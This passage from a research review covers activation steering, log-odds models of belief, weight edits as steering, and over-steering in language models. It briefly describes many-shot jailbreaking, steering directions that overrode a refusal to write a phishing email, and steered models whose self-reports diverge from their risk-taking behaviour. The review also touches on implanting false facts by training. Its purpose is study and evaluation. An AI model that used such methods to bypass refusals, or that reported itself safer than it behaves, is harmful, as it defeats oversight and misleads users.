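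The models with one false fact gave famous fiction an average p(e) of 0.06, far below the roughly 0.5 in Nutter and colleagues' Qwen models, which were trained on hidden behaviours. The training documents may explain the difference, because a corpus full of invented companies and laboratories contains more examples of unfamiliar names treated as real.

The comparison also favours the prompt-conditioned model because none of the test's system prompts contained a tagged fact. That model therefore had no false fact to believe during the test, while each ordinary SDF model had one trained into its weights. A fairer test would put a false fact in the tag before asking about orrenite.

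## Measuring prompts and steering on one scale of belief

Adding examples to a model's prompt can make it more likely to recommend 450°F, and so can adding a steering vector to its activations. A prompt is measured by its number of examples and a vector by its strength, so comparing or combining the two methods requires a common unit for their effects. Bigelow and colleagues use log-odds, and they propose a formula with four fitted numbers that predicts how often a model will show a behaviour under any combination of examples and steering strength.

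### Why log-odds

If an answer has probability p, its odds are p divided by 1 − p, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = log(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, while 0.95 and 0.05 have log-odds of about 3 and −3. The sigmoid function converts log-odds back to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Evidence adds up on the log-odds scale. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is twice as likely if a claim is true as if it is false doubles the odds of the claim, which adds 0.69 to the log-odds from any starting point. The change in probability depends on the starting point. Doubling the odds raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.67, but raises 0.98 only to 0.99 and 0.01 only to 0.02. A steering vector that raises the probability of a behaviour from 1 to 7 percent therefore looks much weaker in terms of probability than one that raises it from 50 to 88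 percent, although both add about 2 to the log-odds.

Log-odds also suit language models because softmax exponentiates the logits, which makes the log-odds between two tokens equal to the difference between their logits. If the only possible answers were "450" with a logit of 2 and "350" with a logit of 6, the log-odds of "450" would be 2 − 6 = −4, and its probability would be about 0.02.

### From examples and steering to a probability

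In most of the experiments, the model was asked whether it would make a given statement and had to answer Yes or No. The prompt began with up to 128 exchanges whose answers all fitted one persona, such as someone interested in music. Another task used sentences from financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" swapped in a fixed way, so the model had to learn the new meanings from the examples.

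Bigelow and colleagues treat the model as weighing a target concept c, such as the swapped labels, against its complement c′, which covers every other way of answering. For a prompt x, Bayes' rule gives

log-odds of c = log(p(c) / p(c′)) + log(p(x|c) / p(x|c′))

The first term is the prior, the model's leaning before it sees any examples. The second is the evidence from the prompt.

If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, N. Earlier studies had found that each new example helps a model less than the one before, following a power law. If the nth example adds A/n^α, the total after N examples is roughly

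(A / (1 − α)) · N^(1−α)

The researchers write the constant in front as γ.

For steering, they assume that a linear probe with weights w could read the concept from an activation h, so that the log-odds are w·h plus a constant. Replacing h with h + m·d, where d is the steering vector and m its strength, then adds m·(w·d). This amount is the same for every prompt, which is why the researchers describe steering as a change to the prior. The full formula is

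log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

It has four quantities to fit:

- b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering.
- a is the change in log-odds for each unit of steering strength.
- γ is the evidence from a single example.
- α sets how quickly further examples lose value. At 0 they all count equally, and closer to 1 the later ones add less and less.

The crossover is the number of examples at which the model becomes as likely to follow the target concept as not. Setting the log-odds to zero gives

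N* = (−(a·m + b) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

Take the relabelled-sentiment task with invented values of a = 1, b = −6, γ = 0.75 and α = 0.5. The formula becomes

log-odds = −6 + 0.75·√N + m

| Examples in the prompt | Log-odds, no steering | Probability | Log-odds, m = 3 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 | −3 | 0.05 |
| 4 | −4.5 | 0.01 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| 16 | −3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.95 |

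Steering with m = 3 moves the crossover from 64 examples to 16. At 16 examples, it raises the probability from about 0.05 to 0.5. The same vector adds less than 5 percentage points when the prompt has no examples, so a researcher who tested it only on such prompts would conclude that it is weak.

Steering against the concept with m = −3 moves the crossover to 144 examples. This matters for many-shot jailbreaking, in which many examples of an assistant giving harmful answers lead the model to do the same. According to the formula, a fixed amount of steering increases the number of examples needed but can't prevent the jailbreak if the prompt can hold enough of them.

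### How well the formula predicts behaviour

Bigelow and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five personas, at 33 steering strengths and 25 prompt lengths. For each prompt length, they averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random sequences of examples. They built the steering vectors with Contrastive Activation Addition and added them at layer 12, which had shown the largest effect in initial tests.

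They then fitted the formula to these averages, leaving out two or three neighbouring strengths at a time, and used it to predict the results at the omitted strengths. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 in the Llama model, 0.98 in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and 0.97 in a Gemma model with 9 billion. For the crossover points, the correlations were 0.97 in Llama, 0.91 in Qwen and 0.97 in Gemma.

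The formula also worked on Llama-3.1-70B, with a correlation of 0.98, although this model needed only a few examples to adopt a persona. The correlation was 0.96 on the relabelled sentences, even though that task has three possible answers. It was lower, at 0.87, for traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

A correlation of 0.98 is easier to reach here than it sounds. Once a model has adopted a persona, its probability stays close to 1 with more examples, so any formula that places the rise roughly correctly will correlate strongly with the data. Most of the steering strengths left out of the fit also lay between strengths used in it, which made them easier to predict. The crossover correlations are better evidence because they concern where the rise happens.

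Additivity could be tested more directly by adding a fourth term to the formula, proportional to m·N^(1−α), and checking whether its fitted coefficient is close to zero. If it isn't, the vector's effect grows or shrinks as the prompt gets longer.

One of the researchers' own experiments suggests that the direction may depend on the prompt. They built new steering vectors from prompts that contained examples. With a single example in the prompt, the new vector pointed in a noticeably different direction from the original and had a weaker effect when scaled to the same length. If the concept had the same direction in every context, the vectors should have been much more alike.

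### Where the sum stops working

For Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted pattern held for strengths between −3 and 3 on three of the personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 on the two involving moral nihilism. The researchers tested strengths up to 10 in both directions and used 29 of the 33 strengths in the fit, presumably leaving out −10, −5, 5 and 10. Strengths aren't comparable between vectors, because the same strength adds more when the vector is longer.

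Outside this range, the answers drifted towards a probability of 0.5, even after many examples that should have made the model nearly certain. Very strong steering can also make a model's output incoherent.

A score of 0.5 is ambiguous in these experiments. The persona's answer was Yes for half of the questions and No for the other half, so a vector that merely made the model say Yes more often would not look successful. But a model that always said Yes, whatever the question, would score 0.5, and so would a model evenly balanced between the two concepts. Anyone using the formula therefore needs to check the individual answers before treating 0.5 as a crossover.

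The formula also isn't useful for a model that a vector fails to steer, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, where steering had no clear effect on behaviour. The researchers suggest that the model may represent the concept non-linearly or not at all, or that their way of building vectors didn't suit it. The linear assumption also has problems beyond this model, since Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers towards four different tasks at four strengths.

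### Whether the scale measures belief

Bigelow and colleagues call p(c|x) the model's belief in the concept. This is partly a matter of definition, because they measure only the probability of an answer that fits the concept and assume that the belief equals it. Their data can show that the formula has the right shape, but not that a belief separate from the answers produces that shape.

The best argument for using the word "belief" is that examples in a prompt and steering vectors enter the model in completely different ways, yet a simple sum predicts their combined effect. That would be a strange coincidence unless both changed a common quantity inside the model.

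The Bayesian interpretation of that quantity is less certain. The formula adds the prior and the evidence together, so a constant shift from steering could just as well be a fixed amount of extra evidence rather than a change in the prior. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would also count independent examples equally, but the researchers added the discount α to match how language models had behaved in earlier studies.

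All the examples in the persona experiments supported the target, so the experiments never tested how the model responds to conflicting evidence. The researchers' derivation implies that equal numbers of examples and counterexamples should cancel out in any order, returning the model to its prior. A curve fitted to one-sided prompts wouldn't normally predict this, so confirming it would make the Bayesian account much more convincing.

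Averaging over prompts can also distort the measured effect of steering. Suppose half of the prompts leave the model at log-odds of −4 and half at 4. The average probability is 0.5, the same as if every prompt left it at 0. Steering that adds 1 to the log-odds raises the average to only 0.52 when the prompts are split, but to 0.73 when they all leave the model at 0. Bigelow and colleagues fit the formula to averages, so their value of a may not describe the vector's effect on any single prompt.

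The formula also covers only two competing concepts at a time, and most of these concepts are ways of answering rather than claims about the world. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found that prompts can change a persona's answers with little change in how the model represents truth. A model's position on this scale could therefore change a lot without the model coming to treat any new claim as true.

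The word "belief" seems justified here only as a name for how strongly a model leans towards one way of answering. Belief depth requires more than that. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, prompted models gave up their false answers much more easily than finetuned ones, so two models can have similar log-odds on a direct question but respond very differently when challenged. Researchers could test this by bringing three copies of a model to the same log-odds on the 450°F claim, one with examples, one with steering and one with SDF, and then giving each the same counterarguments.

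### When a weight edit is steering

Bigelow and colleagues put prompts and steering on one scale, but they didn't include weight edits. Some weight edits turn out to be a form of steering. With a rank-one edit such as ROME's, which adds a matrix uvᵀ to a layer's output matrix W, the layer's contribution to the residual stream for an input h becomes

(W + uvᵀ)h = Wh + (v·h)u

The edit adds the vector u with a strength of v·h, so the direction is fixed but the strength depends on the input. A researcher could get the same result by leaving the weights unchanged and adding (v·h)u during the run.

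Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported an edit of this kind in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to make a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics by changing its weights without training. Qwen often repeats the same lines of reasoning until it runs out of tokens. Astra changed about 0.016 percent of Qwen's weights, and Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent.

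The researchers presented this as the beginning of a new method, in which language models reason directly about weights. Two weeks later, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, argued that Astra had in effect used activation steering with a clever choice of synthetic data. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, describes the procedure:

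1. Write four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it.
2. Compute the difference of means at one layer and scale it to length one, which gives the loop direction u.
3. In layers 15 and 19, choose the 64 columns of the feed-forward block's output matrix that add most along u on looping text. Replace each column w with w − 6(u·w)u.

Subtracting (u·w)u once would remove the column's component along u. Subtracting it six times reverses the component and makes it five times as large, so a column that had pushed by 0.2 towards looping now pushes by 1.0 away from it. Every column changes by a multiple of u, so the whole change has rank one. The multiple for column j is −6(u·wⱼ), and these multiples form the vector v.

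*A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) confirmed this from the published weights. In each edited layer, a single direction, u, accounted for almost the entire change. The 64 neurons behind the edited columns also contributed 40 to 56 percent more along u on looping text than on reasoning that finished, so the edit counteracts u more strongly when the model is looping. At layer 15, the edit reduced the cosine similarity between the residual stream and u from 0.214 to 0.065 on looping text.

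A comparison with a random direction supports the choice of u. In Astra's own tests on training problems, which Barry reports, the unedited model got about 9 percent right. Removing the component along u from every column in the two layers raised this to 33 percent, while removing the component along a random direction raised it to only 12.5 percent. The final edit reached 55 percent.

The two vectors also have separable roles, with u determining what the edit adds and v determining when and how strongly. Barry kept Astra's u and chose a new v by linear programming, which finds the best solution under linear constraints. He required a strong push at looping tokens and almost none at productive ones. His edit changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's and scored 51.7 percent on MATH-500, compared with 50.9 percent for Astra's in the same test. Wang, Hsu and colleagues also improved on Astra's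 edit by training v while keeping u fixed. They found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than the small model's real outputs.

The equivalence is exact, but the log-odds formula doesn't cover Astra's edit. The formula's m is the same for every input, while the strength of Astra's edit changes from token to token, depending on what the model is already doing. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) similarly distinguishes adding a constant vector, which can introduce an absent property, from multiplying an existing component, which can only strengthen, weaken or reverse it. Astra's edit would do nothing if the chosen columns contributed nothing along u. Astra also couldn't meaningfully improve the mathematics of Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops.

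Some weight changes do more than push activations in one direction. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) treats steering and finetuning as two ways to change activations, steering directly and finetuning through the weights. If finetuning adds a matrix D to the weights W, the output for an input h shifts by Dh. When D has rank 16, as in a typical LoRA, this shift can combine 16 directions in proportions that depend on the input. Finetuning also usually changes many matrices, so each shift alters the inputs to later ones. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) seeks to describe prompts in the same terms by condensing a prompt's effect into a reusable weight update.

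### A constant vector stored in the weights

Syed's own edit of the same Qwen model is closer to the steering that Bigelow and colleagues studied. He trained only the weights with the largest gradients, using the model's correct answers to practice problems. In an edit of 1,398 weights, 64 percent were in four columns in the first three layers.

Each of these columns is multiplied by an activation that barely changes from one token to the next. For one of them, the activation has a mean of −2.69 and a standard deviation of only 0.07. Most models could add a constant vector through a bias, a fixed number added to each output, but this model's linear layers have none. Changing a column whose input is nearly constant has almost the same effect:

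added vector ≈ (mean activation) × (change in the column)

To test this explanation, Syed trained an edit confined to the four columns, calculated the constant vector it should add in each of the three layers, and added these vectors to the unedited model. On 96 problems, the model with the vectors got 45.8 percent right, the edited model 42.7 percent, and the original 11.5 percent. The edited model finished its reasoning on 69 problems and the model with the vectors on 57, so the vectors reproduce the edit's accuracy but not its full effect on looping.

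The unedited model already scored 41.0 percent on MATH-500 with its thinking mode off, meaning it answers without reasoning at length first. Most of the improvement in thinking mode therefore comes from removing the loops, and neither edit seems to have added much mathematical ability.

Syed also split the 1,398-weight edit into two parts and tested each on 500 problems. The original model finished its reasoning on 1 or 2 of them. It finished on about 60 with one part of the edit, about 65 with the other, and about 342 with both. Syed suggests that the push works only above some threshold.

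Another possible explanation is that the effects of the two parts add in log-odds. Each part alone raises the log-odds of finishing by nearly 4, from about −5.8 to about −2. Adding both shifts to the starting value gives 1.9, or about 437 finished problems, whereas adding the counts gives only about 125. The actual figure lies between the two, somewhat closer to the log-odds prediction, so the jump doesn't require a threshold. The calculation is rough because it starts from just one or two finished problems, and starting from three would have lowered the prediction to about 390. There is also less reason to expect log-odds to add here than for a single Yes or No, because finishing a long piece of reasoning depends on thousands of successive tokens.

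## Can the effect of a steering vector be predicted?

The log-odds formula predicts a vector's average effect only after researchers have fitted it to results from steering the model at many strengths. Researchers can use a gradient to estimate the effect on a single prompt before steering the model, but the estimate is accurate only for small changes. A vector that works on most inputs can also have the opposite of the intended effect on others.

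### Estimating the effect from a gradient

Let M be the output of interest, such as the logit of "450" minus the logit of "350", and let g be the gradient of M with respect to the activation h at the steered layer. As in the derivation of GradSim, the effect of a small change is about the dot product of the gradient and the change. For a steering vector d added at strength m, this gives

change in M ≈ m · (g · d)

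Suppose the activation is h = (2, 2, 1), the steering vector is d = (2, 0, −1), and the gradient of M at h is g = (0.5, −0.4, −0.2). The dot product of d and g is 1 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.2, so steering with a strength of 0.1 should raise M by about 0.12. On another prompt, the gradient might be (−0.3, 0.2, 0.4), which makes the dot product −1, so the same vector lowers M.

Researchers call this a first-order estimate because it treats M as a straight line, although the slope changes as h moves. The slope changes partly because of normalisation, in which the model rescales the residual stream vector to a standard size before each block uses it. For example, suppose the rest of the model divides h by its length and multiplies the first number of the result by 2.7 to give M. M then starts at 1.8, and its gradient equals the g above.

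| Strength | First-order estimate | Estimate with curvature | Actual change in M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 3.6 | −3.6 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 12 | −68 | 0.69 |

Steering raises the first number but also lengthens the vector, so dividing by its length cancels much of the gain. Increasing the strength beyond 3 shrinks the effect, because the third number makes up a growing share of the length.

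The third column adds a curvature term, ½m²(dᵀHd), where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradient changes. In this example the term is −0.8m². Its size grows with the square of the strength, which is why *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* recommends keeping interventions small. Adding the term improves the prediction at low strengths but makes it much worse at high ones.

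Real models show the same pattern. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested the first-order estimate on the related problem of predicting what happens when a researcher replaces part of a model's activation on one prompt with its activation on another. For the five components with the largest true effects in each of 14 combinations of model and task, the average error was between 7 and 69 percent of the range of true effects. Most of the error came from the layers after the change, so examining only the altered component would have missed most of it.

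Adding the curvature term reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases. In the remaining case, a small Pythia model, the error rose from 22 to 47 percent because the change was too large for the correction. Splitting the change into five steps and recomputing the derivatives at each step lowered the error to 18 percent.

The estimate can also be far too low. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that if a token gets an attention weight of α, the score behind that weight has to rise by about log(1/α) before the weight becomes large. For a weight of 0.001, the required rise is about 6.9. Below that point, the gradient through this weight is close to zero, so a vector can have very little effect at low strengths and a large one at higher strengths.

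### Two exploratory uses

A poor estimate of an effect's size can still be useful for ranking. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a short exploratory project on Gemma-2-2B, used such an estimate to choose which neurons to steer. It compared pairs of prompts, such as one about Dallas that leads to "Austin" and one about San Francisco that leads to "Sacramento". It scored each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two prompts by the gradient of the logit difference. Adding the activation difference for a single high-scoring neuron raised the logit of "Sacramento" by 5.7 and its probability from almost zero to 15.4 percent.

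In another test, steering the 100 highest-scoring neurons out of 239,616 shifted the target logit by 11.06, compared with 0.05 for random neurons. Random neurons are a weak control, since most have little influence on any particular answer. Other controls, which permuted the differences or flipped their signs, sharply weakened or reversed the effect. Predictions were accurate when only a few neurons changed but too high when many did. The project took about 20 hours and used few prompts, so it provides little evidence about how general the result is.

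A second use needs no target answer. For one prompt, let J be the Jacobian (the table of rates of change) from an early layer to a later one. Adding m·d at the early layer changes the later activation by about m·Jd. Repeatedly multiplying a random vector by JᵀJ and rescaling it gives the direction that changes the later activation most. For example, if J triples the first of two numbers and leaves the second alone, the vector (1, 1) becomes (9, 1) and then (81, 1) before rescaling, and soon points almost entirely along the first number.

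This method finds directions to which the model is sensitive, but learning what they do still requires steering with them. In exploratory tests on Qwen3 models, some directions overrode a refusal to write a phishing email, and one made a small base model work through arithmetic step by step. Others changed little more than the formatting.

Very sensitive directions may also be bad ones to steer along. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) found the directions in which the loss on a target token curves most sharply, averaged over 12 prompts. They then steered with only the part of a difference-of-means vector that lies along the 15 sharpest directions. This worked against the intended behaviour on 53 to 100 percent of inputs in all 36 combinations of model, task and layer. That part made up only about 1 to 5 percent of the vector's squared length,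 and removing it improved the generated text in all 25 conditions tested.

The paper counts an input as reversed when the unwanted token is more probable than the wanted one after steering. Some inputs may have met this condition before steering, so the reversal rates could be too high. The improvement in generated text doesn't have this problem.

The sharp directions depend largely on the Jacobian from the steered layer to the output, so they are probably related to the directions the Jacobian search finds. The results are compatible if a highly sensitive direction works well on the prompt used to find it but has different effects on other prompts.

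### Why a vector reverses on some inputs

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied this variation in Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of 1,000 two-choice questions, each set testing one behaviour. For example, the set testing a preference for immediate rewards includes a choice between $10 now and $100 in a week. For 250 questions per set, Braun filled in each answer in turn and recorded the layer 13 activation at the answer token. The steering vector was the average difference between the two answers' activations. He then steered at strength 1 on 500 other questions and measured how much the logit difference between the answers changed.

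The vectors worked on average, but they moved about a third of all questions in the wrong direction. The share ranged from 3 percent in the best set to 50 percent in the worst. In the gradient estimate, g · d is negative for these questions. The log-odds formula cannot account for them because it gives a vector the same effect on every prompt.

Two properties of the training activations predicted how well a vector would work. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector and the individual differences it was built from. If two questions give differences of (2, 1) and (2, −1), their average is (2, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.89 with that average. If they give (1, 2) and (1, −2), the average is (1, 0) and the cosines are 0.45. The differences are equally long in both cases, but the second average is half as long because more of each difference cancels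 out.

A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the sets that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long in the hardest sets. Braun applied each vector at its own length, so some of the weak effects may come from short vectors. Length can't explain the reversals, though, because, to first order, rescaling a vector changes the size of its effect but not the sign.

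The other property is how well the activations for the two answers separate along the steering direction. Braun projected them onto that line and computed

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(variance₊ + variance₋))

If the group means are 1 and −1, d′ is 4 when both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5. When both have a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and the groups overlap heavily. Both d′ and directional agreement had statistically significant rank correlations with the size of the effect and with the share of reversed questions.

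Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six newer Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and 38 datasets. They measured steerability as the slope of the logit difference against steering strength. Its correlation with directional agreement was between 0.63 and 0.82, depending on the model. A signal-to-noise ratio did slightly better overall, at 0.69 to 0.82:

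signal-to-noise = ‖d‖² / (total variance₊ + total variance₋)

Part of this correlation may be an artifact of vector length. A longer vector produces a steeper slope per unit of strength even if its direction is no better, and raises the signal-to-noise ratio. Repeating the analysis with all vectors scaled to the same length would show how much of the correlation remains.

Steerability also seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the model. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scored 24 families of concepts by how closely their representation aligns with the model's output. Scores computed on a Gemma model had a rank correlation of 0.85 with steering effects in a Qwen model and 0.88 with those in a Llama model. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tries to predict whether steering will succeed on individual inputs, using the model's activations early in a response.

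### The limits of a single direction

Braun concludes that steering fails when the model doesn't represent a behaviour along one direction, because adding a constant vector can't capture a more complicated representation. To test whether better training prompts would help, he built vectors from seven prompt formats, some with instructions or worked examples, but none was consistently better. Vectors built from different formats for the same behaviour often pointed in quite different directions, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, yet behaviours that were hard to steer with one format were usually hard to steer with the others.

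The results for individual questions were less consistent. The effects of vectors from different formats were only loosely correlated, and sometimes negatively, so a question on which one vector has a reversed effect may respond normally to another. Braun also cites earlier work that traced part of the variation to models favouring a particular answer token, such as "A" over "B".

Some of his evidence about representation is weaker than it looks. Where the two groups overlapped along the steering direction, he used linear discriminant analysis to find another direction that separated them completely. But he fitted that direction to 1,000 activations with 4,096 dimensions each, then displayed the separation on the same activations. A perfect separation is nearly always possible when there are more dimensions than data points. Separation on new questions would be better evidence that the model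 represents the behaviour clearly in some other direction.

Successful steering doesn't show that a vector matches the model's own representation. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that many different vectors have indistinguishable effects on behaviour. Braun notes that his correlations don't establish causation. A coherent representation could produce both orderly training activations and reliable steering.

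### One vector, four tasks

Much work on steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, that a model represents concepts as directions in its activations. Researchers usually also assume that lengthening a vector strengthens the same concept and that adding two vectors combines their concepts. Hewitt built counterexamples to both assumptions. One is a single vector that selectively steers for a different task at each of four strengths, with writing in a negative sentiment as one of the tasks. The other is a pair of vectors, each trained to steer for its own task, whose sum steers for an unrelated third task.

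Neither result would be possible if the first-order estimate held over the whole range, because doubling the strength would then double every effect, and the effects of two vectors would add. Thresholds in the model can break this pattern. Suppose one neuron starts to respond at strength 1 and makes the text negative, while another starts at strength 2, cancels the first and makes the model write in rhyme. Increasing the strength past 2 then replaces the negative text with rhyme. Training adjusts thousands of numbers in the vector, so it has many opportunities to find one that uses such thresholds.

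These experiments refute the claim that every direction has the same meaning at all strengths. They also show that testing two vectors separately isn't enough to predict their combined effect. Hewitt used gradient descent to find vectors that change meaning, so the experiments don't show that ordinary difference-of-means vectors do. *Whose Effect Is It?* gives a reason to expect the two kinds of vector to differ: optimised directions can change attention in ways that swapping in activations from real prompts doesn't.

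Hewitt anticipates the objection that his vectors are unnatural. He replies that averages of activations are odd too, and that vectors found by gradient descent often steer better. He accepts that some directions may be truly linear and that someone might find a definition of "natural" that excludes his examples. For predicting effects, that definition matters less than how often ordinary vectors behave like his, which could be measured by testing many of them over a wide range of strengths.

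### What the model says and what it does

The measured effect also depends on which output the researcher reads. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) steered four models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, towards or away from risk. It measured behaviour with two games. In one, the model decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other, how far to pump a balloon that might burst. It measured self-report with a general personality questionnaire and one about willingness to take risks.

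The researchers built vectors in nine ways, which fall into four groups. They added each vector to the same layers at the same strength in the games and the questionnaires. They measured the difference between steering towards risk and steering away from it, then divided it by the standard deviation of the same difference for random vectors. They counted a result only if it exceeded 3.5 of these standard deviations.

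| Source of the vector | Median effect on behaviour | Median effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take risks in the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Steering vectors made from descriptions and personality profiles changed self-report in 31 of 40 tests but behaviour in none of 40. Vectors made from the model's choices changed behaviour in all 16 tests and had little effect on the questionnaires. The two columns use different random baselines, so 42.1 against 8.9 doesn't mean that behaviour changed almost five times as much. However, the same pattern appeared in log-odds, and steering more strongly didn't remove it.

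Only the vectors from instructions seemed to affect both, and this was partly an artefact. One instruction was to flip as many cards as possible, so its vector could raise the number chosen without changing the model's attitude to risk. When the researchers removed twelve directions for such shortcuts, the most important being those for large quantities, only 32 percent of the effect on behaviour remained.

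Even the strongest vectors may not represent a willingness to take risks. Those built from the model's choices kept only 7 percent of their effect in the other game, a drop that testing in one game would not have revealed. They came from comparing situations in which the model took many cards with situations in which it took few, and those situations also differed in other ways. The vector could therefore lower the model's estimate of a board's risk instead of making the model more willing to take risks.

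When the researchers added a vector for behaviour to one for self-report, both outputs moved in the same direction in 91 percent of cases. When they reversed the self-report vector, the outputs moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the model. A model could then describe itself as more cautious while taking more risk. This was easier to achieve because the researchers had chosen vectors that mainly affected either behaviour or self-report. Still, the result shows that a questionnaire is a poor way to check whether steering has made a model safer.

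This result covers one trait, measured in single decisions by fairly small models. Training may also connect the two outputs better than steering does. Kocielnik and colleagues cite earlier work in which models finetuned on risky choices came to describe themselves as risk-seeking.

### Checking a claimed effect

Someone who claims that a vector makes a model favour 450°F should report the change for every test prompt as well as the average. An average rise of 1 in the logit difference could mean that it rose by 1 on all 100 prompts, or that it rose by 2.5 on 60 and fell by 1.25 on 40. If the test is multiple choice, "450°F" should be option A half the time and option B the other half, so that a vector that only promotes one letter isn't mistaken for one that promotes 450°F.

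The test should cover several positive and negative strengths, starting low enough for the gradient estimate to be accurate. Once the measured effect departs from the estimate, doubling the strength no longer doubles the effect. Any strength intended for use needs its own test, since the vector may behave differently at strength 3 than at strength 1.

The effect should also exceed that of several random vectors of the same length. Kocielnik and colleagues used eight per model. A stricter control is a shuffled vector, built in the same way as the real one except that the researcher randomly chooses which answer in each training pair counts as positive. Shuffling keeps the general character of the activations but removes their consistent link with the behaviour. With 250 pairs, the differences mostly cancel, and the resulting vector is only about 6 percent as long as a typical difference. The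 researcher therefore has to rescale it to match the real one. A researcher who picked the best layer for the real vector should also pick the best layer for each control.

Finally, researchers should test the vector on more than one kind of output. With the same vector at the same strength, the model could answer a direct question about oven temperature, write a recipe and program a smart oven. If only the direct answer changes, the vector has changed what the model says about oven temperature but not the temperature it uses in the recipe or the oven program. Researchers need separate tests to find out whether the vector also changes unrelated behaviour.

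## Over-steering: when the push damages the output

A vector that makes a model favour 450°F at one strength may leave it unable to write a recipe at a higher one. Over-steering means steering so strongly that the output loses coherence or the model loses ability, whether or not the target behaviour appears. Suppose a user asks a steered model for a cake recipe:

| Outcome | What the model writes |
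|---|---|
| The vector is too weak | A normal recipe at 350°F |
| The effect is strong but harmless | A complete, usable recipe at 450°F |
| Moderate steering has a side effect | A complete recipe at 450°F that also recommends a pizza stone |
| The model is over-steered | "450" again and again, or a list of ingredients that breaks off into fragments |

The damage from over-steering is a side effect of pushing too hard, so reducing the strength removes it. Side effects of the vector's direction are harder to avoid. For example, if the vector partly represents pizza, the model may mention pizza at every strength that changes the temperature.

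In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, instruction following declined steadily as steering got stronger, which suggests that quality usually falls before the text looks broken. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey that covers the same results, reports that stronger steering at later layers made the target concept appear more and more often. At earlier layers, the concept's presence rose and then fell, so steering too strongly there eventually loses the target as well.

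### Preference and utility

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measure the intended effect and the damage separately, using preference for how far the model leans towards the target and utility for whether it still produces a valid answer to the request. They illustrate the difference with an invented restaurant review that has positive preference but almost no utility, because its words of praise alternate with question marks and stray symbols.

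To compute both, they take a question with two prepared answers, A₊ showing the target and A₋ showing its opposite. They treat the probability of each answer as a product:

P(A₊) = P(valid) · P(target)

P(A₋) = P(valid) · P(opposite)

P(target) and P(opposite) add up to 1. Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(valid), and adding the two lines leaves only P(valid). On the log-odds scale, this gives

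preference = log(P(A₊) / P(A₋))

utility = log((P(A₊) + P(A₋)) / (1 − P(A₊) − P(A₋)))

Here is how the two numbers might change for a question about oven temperature with invented probabilities:

| Steering | P("450") | P("350") | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.72 | −1.4 | 2.2 |
| Moderate | 0.72 | 0.18 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Too strong | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.4 | −2.2 |

Preference is the same in the last two rows, but in the last row 90 percent of the probability has gone to tokens that don't answer the question.

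Any two answer probabilities can be split in this way, so no experiment could refute the split. Calling the sum "utility" is an assumption, which is reasonable when a question has only two valid answers. For an open request, such as writing a review, a model could give thousands of good answers, but the sum only reflects how likely it is to give one of the two prepared ones.

When the two answers differ in length, Xu and colleagues optionally use the average loss per token, which no longer gives a true probability. If the average loss corresponded to a token probability of 0.6 for both answers, the two values would add up to 1.2 and the utility log-odds would be undefined.

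### A validity factor

To explain why utility falls, Xu and colleagues assume that a model's activations normally lie in or near a limited region of activation space, and that the later layers work reliably only on activations from around there. Steering moves an activation along a straight line, which sooner or later leaves the region. They describe this with a validity factor D, which is 1 at its highest and falls with distance:

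D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p)

Here m is the steering strength and m₀ is the strength at which the line meets the region. L sets how far the activation can go before validity falls noticeably, and p sets how steeply it then falls. m₀, L and p have separate values for positive and negative strengths, because a push in one direction may damage the output less than a push in the other.

Preference depends on both the push and the validity:

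preference = (α·m + β) · D(m) + b

The number α is the effect of each unit of strength, β is the model's leaning before steering, and b is what remains when validity reaches zero. For utility, Xu and colleagues assume that the steering vector has no direct effect, so that only validity matters:

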